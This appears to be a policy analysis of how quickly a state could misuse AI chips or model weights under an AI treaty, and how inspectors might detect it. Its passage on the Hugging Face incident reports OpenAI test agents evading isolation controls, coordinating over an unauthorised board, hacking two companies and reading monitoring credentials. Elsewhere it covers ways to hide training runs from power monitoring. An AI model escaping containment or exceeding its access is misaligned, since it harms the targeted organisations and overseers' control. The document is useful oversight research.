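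Larger models don't necessarily take much longer to post-train. Applied Compute's *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* claims that the company completed 50 steps of reinforcement learning on Kimi K3 within a day and matched the result that a model a tenth the size had taken several days to reach. ThakiCloud, another company that runs AI workloads, relays a claim by the Chinese developer Z.ai that it merged more than ten specialised models into its GLM-5.2 in about two days, not counting the time spent training those models. Both claims come from companies with something to sell, but they fit the measured figures. A cautious inspectorate would assume that post-training takes days, or a week or two for a project as large as DeepSeek-R1.

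One change costs even less, since anyone who has a model's weights can often remove its safeguards cheaply.

### Published weights

Published weights are the easiest for a state to get, and the main question is how far they trail the best closed models, whose developers do not release the weights.

Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. This gap in capability is about the same as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of around three months.

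The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag closed ones in hacking ability, which matters more here. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, using a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and the simulated networks have no active defenders.

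The most recent estimate doesn't show the gap closing further. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, the best published model for hacking, trails closed models by 6–7 months. When closed models improve quickly, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. AISI says two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps it has seen. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models in tests by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

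Public benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of published models. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's four-month gap would then be nearly eight months. The private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run published models through outside companies, some of which may run them badly.

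A planner can therefore assume that every state already has model weights roughly as capable as those the leading developers had four to eight months ago. Nobody can take these weights back, and AISI notes that people can run copies on private systems that no one monitors.

### Stolen weights and weights at home

A thief doesn't have to wait for a developer to publish its model weights. Copying the files in the loading table over an ordinary office connection would take a few hours, and the owner would still have the original, so a material balance like the IAEA's would show no loss. An inspectorate therefore can't audit weights as it audits chips, and it couldn't easily learn of a theft that the owner had missed or kept quiet.

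A state with its own leading developer may not need to steal model weights, because it can order the company to hand over its best model, including versions the company doesn't sell. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety rules. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported the same month that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the full functions. The restriction is at least partly separate from the weights, since AISI tested an early version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Anyone who controlled the weights and the computers running them could also switch the filters off.

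Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a release doesn't delete the weights, so a model that OpenAI considers unsafe to sell still exists on its computers, within reach of the American government. Chinese developers could also hold unreleased models within their government's reach. Moonshot AI, for instance, offered Kimi K3 as a service about ten days before it published the weights, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

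For these models the lag is zero or negative, because a government could use them before any customer does. This matters most for the United States and China, which have the strongest developers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 one of these unreleased models did damage without any new training. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others.

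An internal research model, comparable in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. According to the company's report, quoted by CyberScoop, the model was not meant for the public and only a few staff used it.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the events of 7–13 July. The tests had resumed on 7 July after an interruption, and the attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own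 agents had probably carried it out.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took complete control of at least one, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for one of the company's security monitoring tools. Axios adds that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

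A rough estimate suggests that 1,200 agents don't need many chips. If the model were as demanding to run as DeepSeek's and every agent worked all the time, then by the rates in the streams table they would need about 24 chips at DeepSeek's own efficiency, 600 at the V4 Pro rate and 2,800 at the lowest rate. OpenAI's model may be much larger, so the true number could be higher. But 2,800 chips would be under 3% of the 100,000-chip stock in the earlier examples.

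The incident is good evidence that a group of agents using an existing model can cause harm within days of starting work. It is weaker evidence about how bad the harm could be. The agents broke into a company and stole code, which is serious but far less severe than the catastrophe the draft treaty is meant to prevent. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. A state that directed its agents at a power grid, with people to help, might do more damage. It might also face better defences, because Hugging Face was not expecting an attack by OpenAI. The incident is not evidence about building weapons, which takes physical work, or about gaining a decisive lead over a rival.

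### The reply that anyone can rent chips

If a model with published weights is dangerous, anyone who can rent a few servers can misuse it. At $2.49 per chip-hour, 16 H100s cost about $960 a day, and 1,000 cost about $60,000. A criminal with enough money could therefore rent the same capability that a state would get by diverting chips from a declared data centre. On this argument, diversion adds scale and secrecy more than capability, so inspectors who count chips are monitoring the wrong thing.

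Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents, so 10,000 missing chips would be 0.05% of the total. Some published models also run without data-centre chips. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models.

The harmful work can be cheap. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. One of AISI's simulated network attacks cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chip inspections, however frequent, would not help against harm that needs only published weights and a few copies of a model. The practical defences are faster security updates and better tools for defenders. Hugging Face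 used GLM-5.2 to help fend off OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The reply is much weaker when the harm depends on scale. Any government could afford to rent 10,000 H100s for a month, which would cost about $18 million, but the chips might not be available. Moonshot AI had to stop accepting new subscribers to Kimi K3 because it was short of computing power. If the danger comes from 100,000 copies of a model working together, enough chips to run them would be hard to get, and inspectors would want to prevent that increase in scale.

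It also depends on today's rental market continuing. Under the draft treaty, 1,000 rented chips would be subject to inspection, and the technical body could have them switched off. Only diverted chips would let a state run a large operation, or post-train a model beyond the limit, without those risks, so secrecy would be a large advantage rather than the minor one it is today.

The reply fails completely for unpublished weights. People outside OpenAI can't run the internal model that attacked Hugging Face on rented chips, because they don't have its weights. A government that obtained such a model would need chips it fully controlled, since a foreign cloud company might notice what it was doing or copy the weights. Hidden chips would let that government use the model without those risks.

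An agreement to stop training would make this case more important over time. At present, a lead based on unpublished weights lasts four to eight months, because other developers catch up and publish. If everyone stopped training, the models that developers had held back on the first day would stay ahead of the published ones for as long as the pause lasted, and each would still be a file that somebody could copy in an afternoon. Diverted chips could run a copied model as soon as technicians had installed them, or within the hour if the chips had not been moved. Continuous control of the chips is therefore the only kind of inspection that would be fast enough.

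## How better algorithms shorten the interval

The training times given so far assume today's methods. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation, by improving the design of models, the way they train them or the data. The usual name for this is algorithmic progress, although better data may account for much of it. Its rate, r, is the factor by which the FLOP needed for a given capability falls each year. For a state with a fixed number of chips at constant utilisation,

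training time after n years = training time today ÷ r^n

because only the FLOP in the duration formula changes. A run of GPT-4's size takes about 58 days on 10,000 H100s. If the FLOP needed falls threefold a year, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 19 days after one year and six days after two. If it falls sixfold, they would need about ten days after one year and less than two after two. The state needs no extra chips for this, so inspectors who counted its chips every week would notice nothing.

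The formula applies only if the end point is a level of capability. Better algorithms don't shorten the time needed to reach a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP, but they make a model trained up to that limit more capable every year. The time needed to install diverted chips doesn't shrink at this rate either, though a state that needs fewer chips will finish installing them sooner.

### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold

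The standard estimate is that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a set level of performance by a factor of three each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 test results from language models of 2012 to 2023 and found that this computation halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives nearly the same range, two- to sixfold, citing a 2024 study. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to the forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The threefold estimate covers only pre-training, and its data end before developers began selling models that reason at length.

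Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrive at about sixfold. They place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and assume that

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The value of k is estimated by comparing models of different sizes that a developer trained with the same recipe. The rate at which b rises is then calculated for the most capable models. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

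Only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data to estimate k, and the estimates differ. Llama 2's k implies fourfold progress, while Llama 3.1's smaller k implies twentyfold, because a smaller k means that less of the improvement came from computation and more from algorithms. The full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher, uses a simpler method. Using models from 2023 to 2025, Scher tracks the least computation any developer had used to reach each level on an index of ten benchmarks. The median rate of decline across levels is 16-fold a year, and an average using his own weights is about 60-fold. Some of the trend lines rest on very few models, and the rates for individual levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. His overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an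 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had used unusually large amounts of computation for their ability, which made later models look efficient. Scher removed both and still found median progress of 16-fold a year and average progress of 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim that those two models drove the result. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models for benchmarks. Even so, the two made similar forecasts for one level of ability. Scher predicted that the computation needed to reach it would fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026, and the critic predicted about 13-fold.

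### Which rate applies to a violator

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Scher measures catch-up, or how quickly developers can match a capability that somebody has already reached. Forecasters of the most advanced AI care more about how much more the leading developers could achieve with the same computation if they had better algorithms. Catch-up is probably faster, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of the model it learned from and took 3% as much computation to train. Scher counts such gains, but Ho and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, exclude models they know to be distilled, because the smaller model's training computation leaves out the work that went into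 the larger one.

A violator would distil from existing models if it could, so the catch-up rate is the right one when those models already have the dangerous capability and the state can obtain their outputs. A state that wants something more capable than any existing model has no stronger model to distil from. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is mainly meant to prevent states from building such a model, so the lower estimates fit it better.

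The gain from a better algorithm may also depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level, which takes larger runs. The researchers estimate that two changes whose benefits depend on scale explain most of the gains up to 2023 that they could account for.

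If they are right, much of the measured progress came from growth in training computation, and a state with a small hidden cluster would benefit less than the averages suggest. Capping training computation would itself also slow progress. But they extrapolate from runs of at most 10^18 FLOP to runs of 10^23 FLOP, and they did not test improvements in data. Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently kept improving for a year without much growth in training computation, which better data would explain more easily.

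Developers also differ in how much computation they need to reach the same capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds gaps of up to 61-fold, equal to nearly four years of progress if algorithms improve threefold a year. A state that stole an efficient developer's methods could therefore shorten its training run by far more than it would by waiting a year for better algorithms.

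The Epoch AI newsletter, which gives its author's personal view, estimates an improvement of about tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. The table applies the main estimates to the 58-day run. The last column gives the time until a tenth as many chips could do the same job in 58 days.

| Yearly fall in FLOP needed | 10,000 H100s, after one year | 10,000 H100s, after two years | Time until 1,000 H100s are enough |
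|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 19 days | 6 days | 25 months |
| Sixfold | 10 days | 1.6 days | 15 months |
| Tenfold | 6 days | 14 hours | 12 months |
| 16-fold | 4 days | 5 hours | 10 months |
| Sixtyfold | 23 hours | 23 minutes | 7 months |

The times of 14 hours or less are underestimates, because runs that small can't use 10,000 chips efficiently. The highest rates come from two years of noisy data, and nobody knows whether they will last. But even the lowest rate in the table cuts a two-month run to less than a week within two years.

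### Hidden sites become harder to find

As the number of chips needed for a violation falls, some forms of control stop working before others. Koopmanschap and Barten define a policy's "enforcement breaking point" as the compute threshold at which the policy stops being effective. They look for breaking points in three tasks: keeping monitored chips from doing prohibited work, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones.

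Monitoring in declared facilities should still work as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a violation, because inspectors check every chip there anyway. It would cost more, since more groups would be able to break the rules. Tracking new chips should also keep working while so few companies can make them. Only three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need, and a single firm makes the most advanced lithography machines. Simpler chips made in secret factories could eventually be enough for a violation, but those factories would still be easier to find than the clusters they supplied.

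Finding hidden sites fails first, because inspectors have many more buildings to check as the sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts (about 100 H100-equivalents). Their 10-megawatt limit for reliable detection is based on a satellite test in which the software found every site above that size and missed all four below it.

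According to the table, a run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 1,000 within 7 to 25 months. Satellites that could detect violations when an agreement began could therefore lose that ability in about two years or less. If inspectors tracked all new production, they would only have to find chips that states had hidden before the agreement began, but those chips would become more dangerous every year as algorithms improved. With 1,000 hidden H100s, the GPT-4-sized run takes about 19 months today. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same run would take a little over six months after one year and about two months after two years.

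The order in which controls fail depends partly on Koopmanschap and Barten's assumption that strict monitoring of declared sites is technically sufficient. They don't consider what happens after someone detects a violation. A government that expelled its inspectors could defeat that monitoring at any threshold. Their argument that small sites are harder to find doesn't depend on this assumption.

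Lowering the limits in step with progress soon becomes impractical. Scher and colleagues calculate that if algorithms improve threefold a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors must monitor shrinks to a third of its size each year. Their limit of 16 H100s would drop to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests starting with a very broad monitoring system instead of expanding it later, but that would burden small users with monitoring from the first day.

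### Whether limits on research could slow this down

The draft treaty would therefore restrict research as well as chips. It would prohibit work that makes general AI models more capable or undermines verification, but allow work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. A similar discovery could come with little warning.

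Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Barnett helped write the draft treaty, so this isn't an independent endorsement, but the table also supports this argument. If research limits halved the yearly factor from 3 to 1.5, the 58-day run would still take 39 days after one year and 26 after two.

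Verifying such limits would be hard. Inspectors could interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers, and the draft treaty would let them check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research. Barnett adds that so few people can advance the field that a government might struggle to recruit them secretly. But researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections, and states may not open classified programmes even if they have nothing to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten leave it to future work to estimate how much bans on research would slow progress, so an inspectorate can't yet count on any particular slowdown.

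Limits on human researchers would also achieve much less if AI systems could do the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether AI research done by AI could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. That requires fast enough growth both in the share of research tasks AI can do and in the amount of research each chip yields. Research keeps accelerating in 49% of simulations overall, but in 0% of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments, which could prevent the acceleration, so 49% may be too high. If research did keep accelerating, inspectors would have to monitor what the declared chips were working on, because interviewing researchers would tell them little.

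### How often the goals would need revision

If algorithms improve by a steady factor of r each year, the training time halves every ln 2 ÷ ln r years. That is about seven and a half months at threefold yearly progress, four and a half at sixfold and three at 16-fold. If an agreement set its timeliness goal equal to today's training time, then after one halving the goal would be twice as long as it should be.

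Governments would struggle to renegotiate a treaty that often, but they could agree on a rule in advance. If they reviewed the goal yearly, they would have to set it for the algorithms expected at the end of each year. For the 58-day run, if algorithms improve sixfold a year, the goal would be ten days from the start. Governments could instead keep the goal and lower the FLOP limit, as the draft treaty allows after it takes effect. At sixfold progress, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would fall to about 1.7 × 10^23 in the first year. A limit set well below the dangerous level allows some delay, but a tenfold margin lasts only 25 months at threefold yearly progress and 15 months at sixfold.

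The IAEA's conversion times stayed the same from 2001 to 2022, even though enrichment became faster. Conversion is largely chemistry and metalworking, which states already knew how to do. A similar table for chips would be wrong by a factor of nine after two years if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, and by a factor of 243 after five.

An agreement would also make the rate of algorithmic progress harder to measure. All the estimates rely on models with known scores, release dates and training computation. If developers stopped training large models, that record would end, and improvements made in a secret programme would not appear in any public benchmark. A cautious inspectorate would have to keep shortening its goals at the rate seen before the agreement until it had good evidence that the limits on research were working.

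## How long detection and response take

The detection time and the response time, which is how long governments then need to stop or offset the violation, must together fit between a diversion and a dangerous result. If a secret training run takes 58 days and governments need 30 days to act, inspectors have to discover it within the first 28. Gan's response window subtracts a similar delay. No AI agreement with inspections exists yet, so the evidence on both delays comes mainly from smuggling prosecutions, surveys of data centres, simulations and the IAEA's experience in Iran.

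### Chips that have gone missing

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and its prosecutions of smugglers give some idea of how long missing chips can go unnoticed. On 1 October 2026 federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company for allegedly smuggling over $300 million of servers to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that the shipments took place in 2023 and 2024 and went through Malaysia and Singapore.

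*3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (WTOP News, 2026) reports a larger case, in which prosecutors charged a senior vice president and two others connected with the server maker Super Micro, but not the company itself. At least $510 million worth of servers allegedly reached China. *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) describes a third case, in which four people allegedly used a front company called Janford Realtor to export hundreds of Nvidia chips.

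| Case | Alleged scale | Shipments began | Charges | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californian dealer | over $300 million of servers | 2023 | October 2026 | 33–45 months |
| Super Micro | at least $510 million of servers | 2024 | March 2026 | 15–27 months |
| Janford Realtor | hundreds of chips | 2023 | November 2025 | 23–35 months |

These times are upper limits on how long discovery took, because investigators usually know about a scheme for a while before they bring charges. But the table can include only discovered schemes. Scher and colleagues estimated that smugglers had brought at least 100,000 H100s into China, far more than the Californian case involves. In one order, the dealer bought 27 servers with H100s for about $7.6 million. At that price, and with eight chips in each server, $300 million pays for about 8,500 H100s. A state with that many could reach the draft treaty's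 training limit in less than a week and train a model of GPT-4's size in about ten weeks.

An inspectorate should do much better than this, because nobody was regularly counting the exported chips. But the Super Micro case suggests that counting alone isn't enough. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), a summary of court records, reports that the company's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. They also allege that in December 2025, on the eve of a government inspection, a broker and others swapped the serial-number stickers. The broker has since pleaded guilty to four counts, while the former vice president denies the charges.

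Inspectors who only counted servers and read labels would have found nothing wrong. Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors would also read the log inside each sampled chip, which a dummy would not have. They would not need to test many. In a related Taiwanese case, prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers entered China. If so, inspectors who picked three servers at random and tested whether they worked would have had a 92% chance of discovering the loss. With tests like these, the detection time for a large theft is roughly the time until the next visit.

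### Checking locations remotely

Remote checks between visits could reveal diversion sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes one that measures delay. A trusted server at a known place sends a request to a chip, the chip proves its identity in its reply, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond and must travel both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 km away. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. Because each exchange is so quick, chips could report every hour or even every minute, which Avellar describes as near-real-time.

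In mid-2026 the method was still a proposal for enforcing export controls. It relies on security functions that chips already have, and Avellar includes it among measures that the United States could introduce within about a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, could make location checks a condition of export, or exporters could run them voluntarily. Independent auditors could also run the checks, but there is no system for accrediting them. The bureau has a small budget and outdated technology. The government has requested $450 million for the bureau for 2027, but Avellar doesn't expect that to solve the problem.

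According to EconoTimes, the Commerce Department announced on 16 November 2026 that advanced chips would need an export licence for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The Californian dealer allegedly used Malaysia and Singapore because exports there needed no licence. The bureau could also require a location check as a condition of the new licences.

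Delay-based checks suit export controls better than they suit an agreement between states. Export officials need to know whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, while inspectors need to know whether it has left the building. An uncertainty of one millisecond in the round-trip time corresponds to 100 km, so a state could move chips across a city without the checks detecting it.

Missing replies may be more informative. A chip can't reply while it is on a lorry or waiting for installation, so Avellar warns that the method reveals little during shipping and storage. But if an agreement required advance approval for every move, as the draft treaty does, 10,000 chips that stopped replying at once would be a reason to send inspectors immediately, even though the cause might be a power cut or a network fault. With inspectors in the country and a right to enter at any time, detection might take a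 day or two, though no one has tested this. A state that misused some chips while they kept replying from their declared racks would not trigger this alarm.

### Hidden sites

Satellites can reveal sites running diverted or undeclared chips by their cooling equipment if the sites are above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents). Koopmanschap and Barten explain that cooling towers usually make economic sense only above 5–10 megawatts and normally stand beside large buildings. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A 10-megawatt AI site needs only about 2,000 square metres, so a row of cooling towers next to it looks out of place.

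Electricity records are less distinctive. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 known sites of this last kind, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. The electricity company also has to cooperate, which a violating state could forbid. Aircraft could take more detailed pictures than satellites, but they need permission to fly over the country.

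Another approach is to trace chips through sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but it is about 100 times the 10,000 chips that can be enough for a violation.

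Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. The buildings Epoch AI has identified house only 15% of the 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used only public information, so intelligence agencies can probably do better.

These figures cover which sites searchers can find, but not how soon. The nuclear record suggests that the search can take years. Iran secretly built its Fordow enrichment plant for about 3,000 centrifuges, and the plant became public in 2009 (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025, *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*). It needed about 3,000 square metres, more floor space than a site with 10,000 H100s. An inspectorate can estimate its chance of finding a hidden AI site of a given size, but it has no sound basis for promising to find one within a month.

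### Forbidden training in a monitored data centre

If the chips stay where they are, inspectors can measure what the chips do instead of searching for them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a power meter could reveal a secret training run. In each training step, the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls regularly. Running a finished model for many users produces more irregular changes.

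The pulse speeds up and slows down during a run, for instance when one chip overheats and the others have to wait for it. A test for a single fixed frequency soon loses the pulse, so Kimpson and colleagues borrow a method from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency drifts. The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Inspectors could clamp the meter to the incoming cable, so they wouldn't have to trust the operator or the chips.

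From five minutes of data, the method detected at least 96% of runs that the operator made no attempt to hide. It raised a false alarm in 1% of recordings where the site was mainly running a finished model. That rate is too high for continuous use, because each innocent site would cause about three false alarms over the 288 five-minute recordings in a day. For longer observation, Kimpson and colleagues combine the evidence from successive recordings, which lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 0.1% per site. If the method performed as well in practice, monitoring 1,000 innocent sites would produce about one false alarm.

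They also tested eight ways of hiding a run, most of which made little difference. Against the most effective one, with the stricter limit on false alarms, the meter performed as follows:

| Time observed | Hidden runs detected |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 44% |
| 6 hours | 75% |
| 24 hours | 87% |

Nearly all the runs that escaped detection for a day would have escaped it however long the meter kept recording. But in a small training experiment, a run hidden in this way needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality. If that also applied to large models, a run of 10^24 FLOP on 100,000 H100s would take 8–39 hours instead of 4–20. Even if it took only 8 hours, the meter would have at least a 75% chance of detecting it before it finished.

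These results come from power readings that Kimpson and colleagues simulated because they had no measurements from a real data centre with many chips. Real readings may be noisier, or a site's equipment may smooth out the pulse. Other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm, so an alarm would justify an inspection but wouldn't prove that anybody had trained a model. Sensors closer to the chips may be more accurate. Kimpson and colleagues cite a study in which a probe on a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work 97% of the time, but inspectors would need much more access to the hardware to install one.

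The meter also cannot distinguish forbidden training from permitted training of the same size, so it would be most useful at sites that have declared that they only run finished models. It does not detect the misuse of an existing model, because innocent sites in the simulation also run existing models. Even the people in charge of a model may be slow to notice misuse. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to establish that its own agents had probably carried it out.

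### From an IAEA finding to the Security Council

IAEA inspectors can't stop a violation they discover. They report it to the director general, who reports it to the 35-state Board of Governors. The Board can vote to find the state in non-compliance and ask the director general to report the finding to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the decision.

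Iran's case is the most recent test of this procedure. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites amounted to non-compliance, according to a Persian text of the director general's report of 13 November 2026, in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The Board needed another resolution to report Iran to the Security Council for that breach, and it passed one on 9 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The finding therefore came about six years after the first of these failures, and the referral came 454 days, or 15 months, after the finding.

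The Security Council may never act on the IAEA board's referral of Iran. The referral passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions, but Russia and China voted against it and both can veto sanctions. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic for that reason. The United States and China, which hold most of the world's advanced AI capability, are both permanent members, so an AI agreement that relied on the Security Council would let each veto any response to its own violations.

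The 15 months don't show how fast the Board could act in an emergency. The finding concerned old traces of uranium, not a fresh theft of weapon material, and a war and a failed deal on inspections came between the two votes. The IAEA can pass on information much faster than governments can agree on what to do. On 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, the director general informed the Board and the Security Council.

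Routine reports are slower than that but much faster than the votes. Before June 2025, the IAEA reported on Iran every quarter. Its report of 26 February 2025 gave the uranium stock as of 8 February, 18 days earlier. If Iran had decided on 9 February to make weapon-grade uranium, the report would have come too late.

### Iran before and after June 2025

In February 2025, Iran had about 275 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from the 90% usual in weapons. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, calculated that the Fordow plant could turn part of this stock into 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium, enough for one bomb, in less than a week, and could produce enough for seven within three weeks. By May the stock had grown, and Lincy and Milhollin estimated that Iran could enrich enough for five weapons in about a week.

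The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of this kind of material within one month. After a week of enrichment, Iran would still have had to turn the product into metal and shape it, which the IAEA estimates takes one to three weeks for such compounds. The whole process would have taken two to four weeks, so with monthly visits, Iran might have finished the components before inspectors discovered that the uranium was missing. Iran would also have needed the rest of the bomb, and Lincy and Milhollin found no conclusive evidence that it had a working design.

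The IAEA inspected much more often than its goal requires. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports near-daily inspections of Iranian facilities before June 2025, although Lincy and Milhollin note that the agency no longer had daily access to Natanz and Fordow, the main enrichment plants. Inspectors would probably have noticed a breakout at a declared plant within days, but governments would still have had only a few weeks to respond. Cochran described the same problem for plutonium in 2005.

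Inspections then stopped altogether. The table is based mainly on the report in Tabnak.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The Board finds Iran in non-compliance |
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel, later joined by the United States, bombs nuclear sites; the IAEA halts its verification work |
| End of June 2025 | The IAEA withdraws all its inspectors for safety reasons |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation |
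| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on how to resume inspections |
| 20 November 2025 | Iran declares the Cairo agreement void |
| 29 January 2026 | The IAEA warns that without access it will be unable to rule out diversion |
| 28 February 2026 | A second war with Israel and the United States begins |
| 9 September 2026 | The Board refers Iran to the Security Council |
| 13 November 2026 | The IAEA reports that it cannot rule out diversion |

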